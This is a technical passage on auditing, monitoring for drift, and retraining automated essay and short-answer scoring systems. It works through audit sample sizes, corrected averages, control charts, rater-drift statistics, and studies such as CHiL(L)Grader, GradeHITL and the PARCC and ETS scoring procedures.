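Models can also overlook obvious faults. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, planted seven faults, one at a time, in an AI-written project. Seven models marked each version three times. The original averaged 95%. Fabricated data brought the average down to 14%, but with any of the other six faults, including a wrong main result, it stayed between 90% and 95%.

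### How many answers to audit

If a fault affects a share p of the accepted scores, the chance that a random sample of n answers includes at least one of them is:

Chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of including at least one affected essay, a random audit must sample about 3/p essays, where p is the share affected. If a fault affects 1,400 of 750,000 essays (0.19%), like one in Massachusetts's state tests, the operator needs to check about 1,600 essays, which would take 133 hours at five minutes each. An audit of 300 answers, as in the earlier budget, would have only a 43% chance of including an affected essay.

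An audit sample can include a faulty score without anyone noticing it. A sample of 1,600 would contain about three of the faulty essays. If people and the machine normally disagree on 20% of essays, the audit will also turn up about 320 ordinary disagreements, and that number can easily vary by 16 in either direction by chance. Three more won't stand out unless the scores are bizarre, such as a zero for a full and sensible essay. Somebody therefore has to read the largest disagreements and look for a cause, not just count them. If auditors recognise only 60% of the faulty scores in the sample, it has to grow to about 2,700 for the same 95% chance of catching at least one.

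Many faults affect only one question or one group of students. Suppose all 1,400 faulty scores belonged to one question that 25,000 students answered. The fault would affect 5.6% of those essays, and an operator who already suspected that question would need to audit only 52 of them.

Stratified sampling divides the answers into groups, for example by question, and draws a random sample from each. With 30 questions of equal size, it wouldn't noticeably improve the odds of catching this fault, because a simple random sample of 1,600 would already include about 53 answers to each question. But it guarantees that no question gets only a handful, and it lets the operator sample more answers where the risk is higher, such as from a question being used for the first time.

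Within each group, the draw must still be random. In *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems*, Singla, Krishna and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm to choose 30% of responses for human scoring and reported average gains of about 20% in accuracy and 26% in QWK. That may be an excellent use of human time, but the errors in a sample chosen to improve scores don't directly show how common errors are in the remaining responses.

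### Correcting an average

An audit can also correct the average of a large set of machine scores:

Corrected mean = machine mean + average of (human score − machine score) in the audit

Suppose the machine mean is 3.20 and human markers scored 400 audited answers 0.15 lower on average than the machine did. The corrected mean is 3.05. If the differences between the human and machine scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.6/√400, or about 0.06. The machine mean adds nothing to this margin because the machine scored every answer.

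The machine scores reduce the number of answers people have to mark. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, people marking 400 random answers without the machine would know the mean only to within 0.10. They would have to mark about 1,100 to know it to within 0.06.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula and proves that the estimate is right on average, whatever the sizes of the two sets. The proof assumes that the human-marked answers come from the same population as the rest, so last year's audit may not correct this year's average accurately.

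AI developers have a similar problem when they use one language model to grade the output of others. People can check only some of the grades, and the grading model has its own biases. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) proposes measuring that bias on a small set of human labels rather than trying to build a perfect grader. More machine-graded examples then make the estimate more precise without adding bias.

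High agreement with people doesn't remove the need for this correction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that tests on uncorrected machine scores too often show a difference between two groups when there is none. By many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect, probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when the machine's scores have little random error. A school authority that compares two teaching methods by machine-scored essays could make the same mistake if the software gives slightly higher scores to the style that one method encourages.

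The better the machine predicts human marks, the fewer human marks an audit needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the saving is about R², the share of the variation in human scores that the machine scores explain. Squaring the rank correlations in Corsi and colleagues' results for the three models combined gives savings of roughly 46% at Cambridge, 23% at Nottingham and 15% at Manchester Metropolitan. Arawjo suggests that a machine is worth using when the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and is too poor below 0.2. By that standard, only the Cambridge scores would clearly be worth using. Very small audits are unreliable. The formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* become inaccurate below 20 human marks, and Arawjo's software reports no results with fewer than 15.

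The correction applies to averages, not individual scores. Claude Opus 4.6 marked OpRaise's essays too harshly on average, so Corsi and colleagues added 3.9 marks to each score. The model's typical error fell only from 7.4 marks to 6.7, because adding the same amount to every score can't correct its tendency to give middling marks.

They then stretched the marks to match the spread of the human marks. QWK rose to 0.49, from 0.46 with the shift alone, but the typical error went back up to 7.6 marks because stretching the marks also magnifies the errors on individual essays. A school authority could report a corrected average for a district, but subtracting 0.15 from every student's score would leave most of the individual errors in place.

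### Four causes of drift

An audit that was reassuring in January may be out of date by June. Scores can drift for four reasons:

- **New questions.** The machine may handle them less well than the old ones.
- **Changed students or writing habits.** A different group may take the test, or students may start to write differently.
- **Changed human standards.** Markers may become stricter or more lenient, so the reference scores shift.
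- **A changed model.** The operator or supplier may update or replace the software.

Generative AI is already changing how students write. Corsi and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of British undergraduates had used it to prepare assessed work. The models in OpRaise's test rewarded features such as vocabulary and sentence structure more than examiners did, so machine scores may rise more than human ones if chatbots polish students' prose without improving the content. The effect may vary by university, since machine marks were more closely tied to these features than human marks were at Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan, but not at Nottingham.

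A change in the average machine score doesn't prove drift, because the students may simply have done better or worse. The gap between human and machine scores on the same answers is more informative. Combined with a set of old answers that both people and the machine score again, it can help identify the cause:

| Cause | Machine rescores old answers | People rescore old answers | Audit of new answers |
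|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | No change | No change | Gap changes on new questions only |
| Changed students or writing habits | No change | No change | Gap changes on repeated questions too |
| Changed human standards | No change | Scores shift | Gap changes |
| Changed model | Scores shift | No change | Gap changes |

Several causes can operate at once, and the first two are hard to separate when every question is new, as in English exams. Without the old answers, an operator could also confuse a change in the markers with a change in the machine. For example, if markers become stricter, the machine's scores will look more generous in the audit even if the machine hasn't changed.

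When the students change, errors can grow for two reasons. More of the work may fall in the range where the machine was always inaccurate, or the machine may have become less accurate on work of the same standard. Corsi and colleagues separated these effects when they compared universities. The typical error was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, but the mix of grades explained only 0.4 marks of the difference. The other 2.7 marks came from larger errors on essays in the same grade band. An operator could compare two years of audits in the same way.

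### Rescoring old answers

Rescoring old answers by machine costs little, so an operator can do it every week. An engine with fixed weights should reproduce every score exactly, and any difference means the software has changed. A language model's scores vary even when the software hasn't changed, so the operator first has to measure that variation. When Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 of the essays five times, the least stable model moved about 13% of them into a different degree band without any update.

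To check whether human raters' standards have shifted, the operator can mix previously rated answers in with new ones, preferably so that the raters can't tell which are which. ETS describes a test, scored from 1 to 5, for which staff compared the new ratings of old answers with the original ones at each score. If the average moved by more than 0.25, for instance if answers originally rated 2 now averaged above 2.25, staff investigated and considered retraining the raters or clarifying their materials.

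The results can be misleading if the operator chooses the old answers by their original scores. Imagine a one-mark question on which 80% of answers originally got 1 and 20% got 0. Markers disagree to some extent even when standards are stable. On a second reading, 10% of the 1s become 0s and 40% of the 0s become 1s. For a set of 100 old answers, the result depends on how many of each the operator picked:

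| Answers chosen | 1s that become 0s | 0s that become 1s | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ones and 20 zeros, as in the original results | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 50 ones and 50 zeros | 5 | 20 | +0.15 |

The markers seem to have become more lenient in the second row, although their standard hasn't changed. This is because a set with equal numbers of each score contains too many 0s, and a marker who changes a 0 can only raise it.

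Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, studied this problem in a simulation at ETS. They tested 78,750 combinations of the number of answers, the scoring scale, the size of the change and the way of choosing old answers, running each combination 1,000 times. The usual method, a paired t-test of whether the average has changed, gave far too many false alarms when the set of old answers had equal numbers of each score, and generally too many when half the set was chosen that way. It was reliable only when the set had the same mix of scores as the original results.

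Their solution is to compare the new scores with second readings from the original session, separately for each original score. In the example, 40% of the 0s became 1s in the new scoring, the same share as in the original second readings, so there is no sign of drift. They then combine the results into one overall measure. False alarms averaged about 2% or less, regardless of how the researchers had chosen the old answers.

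The best of the six measures gave more weight to scores that had been common originally, and it detected 79% of the simulated changes on average. A measure based on the order of the scores, not the distances between them, did almost as well. But many of the simulated changes were large, equivalent to a half or full standard deviation in students' ability. Smaller changes would be harder to detect, particularly with only 50 answers.

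The method needs second human readings from the first session, which an operator can't collect later under the old standard. But it lets the operator include extra examples of rare scores, which help diagnose what has gone wrong. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of American pupils, uses a mixed set partly for this reason. Donoghue and Sgammato point out that the same statistical problem arises when comparing an engine with people, or a new engine with the old one. The problem also affects the 0.25 rule, at least at the ends of the scale. If 30% of the answers originally rated 1 usually get a 2 on a second reading, their second ratings will average 1.3 and the rule will flag them even without drift.

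### Control charts and subgroups

A control chart helps an operator separate drift from ordinary variation. It plots a statistic for each day or batch around its normal value, with limits that it should rarely cross, usually three standard errors on either side. ETS researchers have studied this kind of monitoring. *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters* (Wang and von Davier, 2014) compared ways of tracking the severity of both an essay engine and human raters. *Monitoring the Performance of Human and Automated Scores for Spoken Responses* (Wang, Zechner and Sun, 2018) used charts for scores on spoken answers.

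Suppose people audit 100 answers a day. The human score is normally 0.15 below the machine score, and the differences again have a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error of the daily average is 0.06, so the limits are −0.33 and +0.03. If machine scores suddenly rise by 0.1 for the same answers, the difference will average −0.25, which is still inside the limits. The daily average then has only a 9% chance of crossing them, so the operator would wait 11 days on average for an alarm.

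Another common rule is to investigate when seven points in a row fall on the same side of the normal value. After this shift, there is about a 70% chance that the first seven daily points will all fall on one side. Without any shift, the chance for a given week is under 2%. The rule is well worth having, although every added rule adds some false alarms.

The overall gap between human and machine scores can stay steady while changes in different groups cancel out. Williamson notes that studies have found that AI marking performs differently across demographic groups, and Wang and colleagues recommend analysing results by question and by group of test takers. The operator should compare this gap across groups, not just the groups' average scores, which may differ for many other reasons. This check can still miss a bias that the human markers share.

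Audits need extra answers from small groups of students. If a group makes up 5% of students, a random audit of 400 answers will include only about 20 from that group, and the margin of error for the group will be about 0.26. To reduce it to 0.06, people would have to mark 400 answers from that group alone.

When the operator takes extra answers from a small group, they have to weight the overall average by the group's real share of answers. If the group makes up 5% of answers and has a gap of −0.35, and the gap for everyone else is −0.14, the correct overall gap is −0.15. Sampling equal numbers from both and ignoring the weights would give about −0.25.

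Checking many groups and questions also produces false alarms. With 20 checks at the usual 5% level, an average of one will look significant by chance, so the operator should confirm a result on a fresh sample before acting on it.

### How much severity can change with a new model

Changing the model can shift scores far more than the examples above. Alexander had seven models from five developers mark 56 data science projects by undergraduates, which teaching assistants had already marked. The comparison covered 22 rubric items worth 100 points:

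| Model | Average gap from teaching assistants | Correlation with their marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | −6.3 | 0.46 |

Replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Claude Opus 5.5 would lower the average mark by 31 points, although Claude Opus 5.5 ranks the projects slightly better. Marks also differ between models from the same developer. GPT-6 Sol marked seven points lower than GPT-6 Luna, and the two Claude models were about 35 points apart. An operator who chose a model only by how close its average mark was to the assistants' would have picked Claude Haiku 4.5, which was the worst at ranking the projects.

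These gaps are probably larger than most operators would see. The models had no report on whether the students' code ran, and they used a slightly different rubric. All the projects came from one kind of assignment, and the teaching assistants may have been generous. The comparison also covers different models rather than successive versions of one model.

When the models marked projects written by AI systems and did have a report on the code, their average marks were closer but still ranged from 55% to 78% for the same work. When one model marked the same project three times, its marks differed by almost 4 percentage points on average, so random variation between runs can't explain most of the 23-point gap between the strictest and most lenient models. Before switching models, an operator can run the old and new ones on the same few dozen human-marked answers, which should be enough to reveal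 a shift of this size.

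## Retraining the model on human corrections

When an audit shows that machine scores have drifted from human ones, the operator can retrain the model on newly marked answers. This makes sense if the questions or the students have changed. If the markers have unintentionally become stricter, retraining would build their mistake into the model. If a supplier's update has shifted the scores, going back to the earlier version is quicker, provided the supplier still offers it.

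A scoring engine already trained on several hundred answers to a question will gain little from several hundred more, unless they contain something the earlier answers didn't. In *Improving Reliability Throughout the Automated Scoring Development Process*, Foltz, Rosenstein and colleagues (2012) trained Pearson's engine on samples of different sizes from four essay questions. Agreement with human scores levelled off at about 200 essays, although they still advise about 500 for a high-stakes test. Barber, Hemenway and Wolfe, also at Pearson, report a similar pattern for a newer kind of engine in the National Council on Measurement in Education's *Artificial Intelligence in Measurement and Education Conference (AIME-Con)* (2025). With carefully tuned training settings, its average QWK was 0.82 after training on either 256 or 1,024 marked responses.

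### Changing the wording or the parameters

Retraining changes a model's parameters, whereas an operator who only prompts a model must revise the wording of the rubric, instructions or examples.

Anyone can read, debate and reverse a change to the wording of a prompt or rubric, and even a small change can help a lot, as loosening the rubric did in the Amsterdam programming course. Retraining can pick up patterns that nobody has managed to put into words, but nobody can read the changes it makes to the model, and it can alter scores on questions unrelated to the corrections. A new prompt can also have side effects, so it needs the same tests as a new model.

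If the new wording changes what earns a mark, the human markers need it as well. Otherwise they and the machine will apply different rubrics, and the next audit will count the resulting disagreements as machine error.

### From a correction to a new version

A careful operator would retrain in this order:

1. Collect the answers that people have marked, and record for each one the machine score, the version that gave it and whether the reviewer saw it.
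2. Have a second person mark the same answers without seeing any earlier mark, and settle the disagreements.
3. Add older marked answers, so that the model doesn't lose what it already knew.
4. Update a copy of the model and leave the current version alone.
5. Recalibrate the copy's confidence, because the old threshold may no longer mean the same thing.
6. Run both versions on answers that played no part in training or recalibration and that people have marked blind. Compare them by question and by group of students, and include some answers from earlier exams.
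7. Release the new version if it is better, and keep the old one so that it can be restored.

The comparison in step 6 needs a large set of test answers. Suppose the old version scores 400 of 500 answers correctly and the new one scores 415, because it corrected 45 of the old version's errors and made 30 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, chance could produce a difference of about 17 in either direction (1.96 × √75), so a gain of 15 is weak evidence that the new version is better. With 1,000 answers and the same proportions, the gain would be 30, which exceeds the 24 that chance could produce. Two people marking those 1,000 answers at two minutes each would need about 67 hours in total. Somebody should also read the answers with new errors, since they may all come from one question.

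### How CHiL(L)Grader learns

CHiL(L)Grader, which Raikote and colleagues published in March 2026, puts most of these steps into one algorithm. They started with Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on marked answers from earlier exams. The algorithm then works through a new exam in batches:

1. For each answer, the model computes a probability for every permitted grade, adjusted by temperature scaling.
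2. If the highest probability reaches the threshold, the machine score stands. Otherwise a person grades the answer.
3. The human grades go into a correction set, which grows from batch to batch.
4. For each question in that set, software finds the three most similar questions in the old training data and adds examples from them. This is the replay.
5. The model trains on the corrections and the replayed examples together.
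6. The software chooses a new temperature, using the answers whose machine scores stood, and the next batch begins.

Step 5 uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. If W is one of the model's tables of parameters, the updated model uses

W + (α / r) × B × A

where B is a tall, narrow table with r columns and A is a short, wide one with r rows. Raikote and colleagues set r to 16 and α to 32. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while A and B together contain only 128,000. Training is therefore cheap, and an operator can return to an earlier version by restoring its adapter.

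### Catastrophic forgetting and replay

Fine-tuning a model on a few dozen corrections can make it less accurate on all other answers, because nothing in the process protects its accuracy outside the training set. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Replay is meant to prevent this by including old examples in the training data, so that an update that worsens the model's scoring of them also raises the training error.

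In one run without replay, the QWK of the accepted scores fell from 0.863 before the update to 0.025 after it, barely better than chance. That run used Llama-3.1-8B rather than the Qwen model in the final system, and Raikote and colleagues report no run of the same model with replay. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 0.854 to −0.071 even with replay. These results show that a small update can ruin a grader. They are weaker evidence that replay prevents this, since one model collapsed without it and the other collapsed with it.

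### What the corrections achieved

Raikote and colleagues tested the system on three collections of answers. DAMI comes from a master's course in data mining, with questions marked out of 5, 8 or 10. SciEntsBank contains school science answers, and all its test questions were new to the model. EngSAF comes from engineering courses and uses scores from 0 to 2.

| Collection and batch | Coverage | QWK of accepted scores before update | After update | QWK of machine scores on routed answers |
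|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMI, 1 (no update yet) | 97.7% | 0.721 | – | – |
| DAMI, 2 | 35.1% | 0.458 | 0.882 | 0.535 |
| SciEntsBank, 1 (no update yet) | 70.1% | 0.436 | – | 0.000 |
| SciEntsBank, 2 | 36.1% | 0.426 | 0.764 | 0.253 |
| SciEntsBank, 3 | 43.2% | 0.390 | 0.410 | 0.327 |
| SciEntsBank, 4 | 47.5% | 0.412 | 0.715 | 0.501 |
| EngSAF, 1 (no update yet) | 95.9% | 0.589 | – | 0.441 |
| EngSAF, 2 | 92.2% | 0.686 | 0.693 | 0.070 |
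| EngSAF, 3 | 93.1% | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.049 |
| EngSAF, 4, threshold 0.5 | 90.3% | 0.584 | 0.672 | 0.085 |
| EngSAF, 4, threshold 0.8 | 44.6% | 0.602 | 0.840 | 0.420 |

The rise on DAMI from 0.458 to 0.882 may overstate the effect of retraining, because the second figure describes only 46 of the 131 answers in the second batch. Coverage had fallen to 35.1%, although the threshold stayed at 0.4. The model also had little to learn from, since human checkers changed only about three of the 130 machine scores in the first batch, and the only other training material was some replayed examples.

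Across all 131 answers, the model's average error fell only slightly, from 1.71 marks to 1.65. It fell from 2.31 to 2.02 on the 42 answers to new questions, but rose slightly on the 89 answers to familiar questions, where exact agreement dropped from 41.6% to 30.3%. The accepted scores seem to have improved mainly because far fewer answers passed the gate. In another run, with the threshold at 0.5, the accepted scores had a QWK of 0.925 before any corrections and 0.916 after them, while coverage fell from 26.2% to 17.6%.

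The QWK of 0.882 also suggests closer agreement than there was. The published percentages imply that only 21 of the 46 accepted scores matched the reference score exactly, although 41 were within one mark. In an exam where every mark counts towards a grade boundary, more than half of the accepted scores would count as wrong.

SciEntsBank provides better evidence of learning. QWK over each whole batch, including both accepted and routed answers, rose from 0.305 in the first batch to 0.619 in the fourth, and even the machine scores on routed answers improved steadily. The batches contained different answers, so some of the rise could come from easier ones. The third batch is worrying because QWK among accepted scores fell from 0.764 to 0.410 while coverage rose. Raikote and colleagues attribute the fall to a temporary change in the answers. In a live exam, the operator would have seen the machine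 accept a larger share of answers and, without an audit, would have had no sign that its scores had become much worse.

On EngSAF, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) barely changed while machine scores were accepted for more than 90% of answers. QWK among accepted scores reached 0.840 only when the researchers raised the acceptance threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, which halved the share of answers with accepted machine scores.

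The paper's abstract reports expert-level quality, meaning a QWK of at least 0.80, on 35–65% of responses across the three collections. Only two rows of the table reach 0.80, at 35.1% and 44.6% coverage, and neither is from SciEntsBank. The researchers looked for thresholds that gave roughly 35–65% coverage, so the range partly reflects their target. They chose 0.4 for DAMI after comparing set-ups by their results on the second batch, so that batch was not a held-out test.

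In these experiments, whenever the software sent an answer for review, it used the reference grade in place of a human correction. The simulated reviewers therefore never missed an error, copied the machine's grade or disagreed with one another. Raikote and colleagues leave testing on live exams and with several instructors for future work.

### Recalibrating when nobody has marked the accepted answers

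In the last step, CHiL(L)Grader chooses a new temperature by comparing the model's confidence on accepted answers with how often it was right. This was possible in the simulation because those answers had reference grades, but in a live exam nobody will have marked them, so the comparison cannot be made.

An operator who treated the accepted scores as correct would make the system steadily more confident. The apparent accuracy would be 100%, so fitting the temperature would push confidence as close to 1 as possible. In the earlier example with logits of 1, 2 and 4, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 would raise the top grade's probability from 0.84 to 0.98. Answers that the gate used to stop would now pass, although the model would be no more accurate on them.

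Testing the model on the routed answers is no better, because it has just trained on them and will look more accurate on them than on new work. They are also the answers it was least sure of.

The blind audit can help solve this problem. Suppose the operator kept the machine's scores for 6,000 of 10,000 answers, routed the other 4,000 to people, and had people audit 300 of the 6,000. Each audited answer then represents 20 answers. If the operator also keeps a random 400 of the routed answers out of training, each of those represents 10. With these weights, the 700 answers represent the whole batch, and the operator can use them to choose the temperature and the threshold. The operator cannot also use them for the final test, so it has to enlarge the audit or mark another sample.

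Recalibration can also make the gate let through too few answers. When Raikote and colleagues reduced the DAMI marks to a three-point scale, the temperature after the update was 1.969, close to the 2.0 limit of their search, and only 4.6% of answers passed the gate at a threshold of 0.8. An operator should check coverage after every update, since a sudden rise or fall may come from the change in temperature rather than from the answers themselves.

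### GradeHITL and questions about the rubric

*LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GradeHITL, a system that adds human knowledge to the rubric and never changes the model's parameters. GPT-4o grades a set of answers that people have already marked, then generates questions about anything unclear in the rubric or the examples, such as what a technical term means or how fully an answer must express an idea. A human expert answers questions that arise from low-confidence grades. In the experiment, a language model answered the rest.

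Software keeps a question and its answer only if adding them to the prompt leads to a correct grade. The system then uses the remaining pairs to identify why it misgraded other answers and adds explanatory rules to the end of the rubric. It can't change the question, the key concepts or the expert's original scoring rules, and a person can read every addition before it takes effect.

Li and colleagues tried it on 1,376 responses to six questions about teaching mathematics. Two experts had scored each response on a three-point scale, with a third settling disagreements. The system refined the rubric on 80% of the responses and the researchers tested it on the other 20%, or about 46 per question. They compared it with a plain prompt and with GradeOpt, an earlier system that rewrites the rubric from the same kind of errors without asking anyone:

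| Question | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, GradeOpt | Accuracy, GradeHITL | QWK, GradeOpt | QWK, GradeHITL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 86% | 89% | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 51% | 70% | 72% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 60% | 75% | 77% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 70% | 84% | 86% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 51% | 73% | 77% | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 66% | 89% | 91% | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Automatically rewriting the rubric produced most of the improvement, raising average accuracy from 62% to 79.5%. The questions and answers then raised it to 82%, which is roughly one more correct score per question in the test set. Accuracy rose on all six questions, but QWK fell on question 3.

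When the system picked question-and-answer pairs at random instead of using a selector trained to find helpful ones, average accuracy was 79.5%, the same as with no questions. An operator who pastes every clarification from the markers into the prompt may therefore gain nothing.

On question 2, an older model that had learned to give nearly everyone the same score was right on 79% of responses. That was more than GradeHITL, but the older model's QWK was zero.

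The method still needed about 180 marked responses per question, on top of the expert's time. With that many, an operator could also begin to train a scoring engine. But people can check changes to a rubric, which matters more in an exam than one extra correct score in 46.

### Corrections that come only from hard cases

Retraining on reviewers' corrections uses only the answers that were routed to people, so the new training data includes few clear successes, clear failures or mistakes the model made with high confidence. The 54 wrong scores accepted at a threshold of 0.80 in the earlier example will never appear as corrections unless an audit finds them, no matter how often the operator retrains the model.

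Hard cases might still be the most useful ones to learn from. Active learning, a family of methods for choosing which examples people should label, often relies on that idea. Barber, Hemenway and Wolfe tested it on eight reading and writing questions from American school tests. Their engine started with 16 scored responses, then received more in four rounds. In one version it got the responses it was least certain about, and in another a random selection. The table shows the QWK for each, grouped by how well human scorers had agreed on the question:

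| Scored responses | Good agreement: random / uncertain | Acceptable agreement: random / uncertain | Poor agreement: random / uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.79 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.71 |
| 128 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
| 256 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.73 / 0.71 |
| 384 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.74 |

Choosing uncertain responses worked no better than choosing at random where scorers agreed well, and clearly worse where their agreement was acceptable. Where agreement was poor, choosing uncertain responses helped with 64 responses but not with more. Three other selection methods did no better overall, although one, which used a language model to pick essays that looked hard to score, reached 0.73 with 64 responses, compared with 0.67 for random selection.

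The test probably favours random selection somewhat, because the researchers had tuned the training settings on random samples. It also used engines trained almost from scratch, whereas a retraining loop updates a model that has already seen many ordinary answers. Replay should help in a loop by putting ordinary answers back into the training data. But the result undermines the assumption that the answers hardest for a model to score must be the most useful for training it.

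The spread of scores in the training set also matters. When Foltz and colleagues varied the number of essays with the lowest score in a training set of 300, the engine did best with about 20 to 40, and 50 or more seemed to make it slightly worse. If routed answers cluster in the middle of the scale, the operator needs to add some from the ends.

Training on part of the random audit would expose the model to very few of its confident mistakes. In an audit of 300 accepted answers with a 9% error rate, people would find about 27 errors, and half of the audit should be reserved for testing. Once someone recognises a pattern in those errors, it is more productive to search for similar answers and have people mark a few dozen.

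### Learning from faulty marks

Corrections can be wrong too. In the same example, the reviewers left about 63 of the 400 routed answers with wrong marks, and 58 of those were machine errors they had missed. Retraining on those marks would give the model these mistakes as correct answers.

Anchoring does less damage, because a reviewer who corrects only part of the error still moves the model's score closer to the correct one. If the machine gives 5 to work worth 8, and the reviewer puts a weight of 0.44 on the machine's mark, as the pathologists did on the AI's estimates, the reviewer enters 6.7. If the new version learns to give 6.7, the next reviewer enters 7.4, so the error shrinks with each round. In the meantime, the operator would underestimate the error, because the original machine score is 1.7 marks below the reviewer's 6.7 but 3 below the correct mark.

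A model retrained on human corrections can also learn the reviewers' faults. Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, used data from a large writing test to study the effect of flawed raters on automated scoring. Scoring engines could reproduce the raters' severity (marking everyone down) and centrality (avoiding the ends of the scale). Language models already tend to pull marks towards the middle, so training one on reviewers who avoid extreme marks could make that bias worse. The usual comparison with human scores might not reveal the bias if the same raters also marked the test set.

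Inconsistent human marks also limit how much retraining can help. Across 87 essay questions in American schools, Foltz and colleagues found that the engine agreed with human raters more often on questions where the raters agreed more often with each other (a correlation of 0.73). They recommend having two people score every training essay and a third settle any gap of more than one point, so that the engine learns something closer to a consensus than to one rater's habits. In the budget for 10,000 answers, 500 training answers had two human scores each. Scoring those answers twice is probably a better use of 33 hours than training on 1,000 unconfirmed corrections.

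*Creating Model Retraining and Logging Infrastructure to Grow QUICK-Comments* (Goto and Paley, 2022) describes a loop with few of these protections. QUICK-Comments suggests scores and feedback to teachers on ASSISTments, a free American mathematics platform, and teachers can accept, change or ignore the suggestions. In this student project, Goto and Paley built software that automatically retrained a separate model for each problem on the grades teachers had given. A suggestion that a teacher accepted without much thought could therefore become training data. The software treated the most recent model as the best one without testing its accuracy against the previous version.

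It did keep the old models, along with a log of the data behind each new one, so that researchers could compare them later or trace a fault to its source. That may be enough for homework suggestions that a teacher can ignore, but in an exam it would be reckless to assume that the most recent model is the best.

### How testing programmes train their engines

Large testing programmes are more cautious. PARCC's technical report for 2016 describes an engine trained on human scores from the same testing session in which it was later used. The states had just changed the rubric for two of the three types of essay, so the previous year's scores were of no use for those. People scored the first essays to arrive, and once a question had enough scored essays, Pearson trained its engine on them and started using it for that question. The states expected the engine to supply about 67% of the scores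 for online essays, although Massachusetts, and New Jersey in some grades, chose to have people score everything first.

Pearson checked the human scores before training the model on them. It wanted two scorers to agree exactly on at least 65% of essays, and it wanted at least 40 essays at the highest scores. When scorers disagreed too much, staff cancelled some of the scores, gave clearer directions and had the essays scored again.

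The main test for release used essays whose scores experts had agreed on. Staff also mix these essays into human scoring to check the scorers. The engine had to match the experts' scores at least as often as human scorers did. If too few people had scored those essays, the engine was tested on held-out essays instead, where its rate of agreement with human scores could be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two people. If the engine failed, Pearson could still release it and send more of the essays with uncertain scores to people. If that wasn't enough, Pearson tried another model or collected more human scores.

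The checks had gaps. The expert-scored essays accumulated over the whole session, so for many questions Pearson had to rely on the second test. It also stored students' personal data separately from their essays and could compare groups of students only after the engine went live. If the engine persistently did badly for some group, the plan was to consider cancelling its scores and returning to human scoring until a better model was ready.

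Illinois still uses the same arrangement. According to the Illinois State Board of Education's *Illinois Assessment of Readiness (IAR) 2024–2025 Technical Report*, Pearson's engine was expected to supply about 90% of the scores for online essays in spring 2025. People were to score essays while the engine was being trained and whenever its score was uncertain. Pearson advertises in *Automated Scoring* that the engine "learns from humans in real time". In the procedure that PARCC describes, however, the engine starts scoring only after it has trained on a sample and passed a test.

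ETS's *Using AI for faster and better scoring* (2024) describes a ten-step process for TOEFL. People score a set of answers, ETS trains a model on them, and a pilot and a fairness review follow before release. After release, both the model and a person evaluate every answer, a second person steps in if they disagree, and ETS reviews the scores for fairness and drift. The one-page account says ETS will "continuously evaluate and refine" the models but gives no retraining timetable or results. Because every answer gets a human score, ETS can retrain on a random selection instead of relying on hard cases, and the human raters can't copy the machine score if they don't see it.

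There appears to be no published evaluation of whether repeated retraining improves scoring over several live exam sessions. PARCC's criteria show whether an engine was good enough to start, and the CHiL(L)Grader experiment tracks simulated corrections over at most four batches.

### Updating continuously or freezing a version

If a model changes while an exam is still being given, two students can hand in the same work and get different scores because one of them sat the exam a week later. The Illinois State Board of Education says that without standard scoring procedures, nobody can be sure that differences in scores reflect differences in ability. On a paper with 20 questions, a new version that gives an average of 0.05 marks more per question raises the average total by a whole mark, which is enough to pass a student who would otherwise have failed by one mark.

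Continuous updating suits work where scores don't have to be comparable. A teacher who reviews every suggestion on homework benefits from a model that learns to recognize the class's latest misconception, and an occasional bad update does little harm. Continuous updating also has some appeal when marking begins on an exam with entirely new questions, because the model improves a great deal from the first few hundred human marks.

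For an exam, the better default is to freeze the model before it scores any answers, as Texas does with the engine for its state tests. The gains from frequent updates are still uncertain, and on DAMI and SciEntsBank the updates came with large swings in coverage or accuracy between batches. Freezing the model also lets the operator audit it properly, because every audited answer is evidence about the version that scored all the others. With weekly updates, an audit of 300 answers over six weeks would include only 50 from each version.

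If the model is frozen, a fault discovered in the first week will still be there in the last. The operator can send all answers to the affected question to people. If that would take too many hours, the operator can release a corrected version and have it rescore every answer that the old one accepted. Machine rescoring takes little work, and it puts those students back on one standard, provided that the results aren't out yet. Some of those answers will fail the new version's gate, and people will have to mark them.

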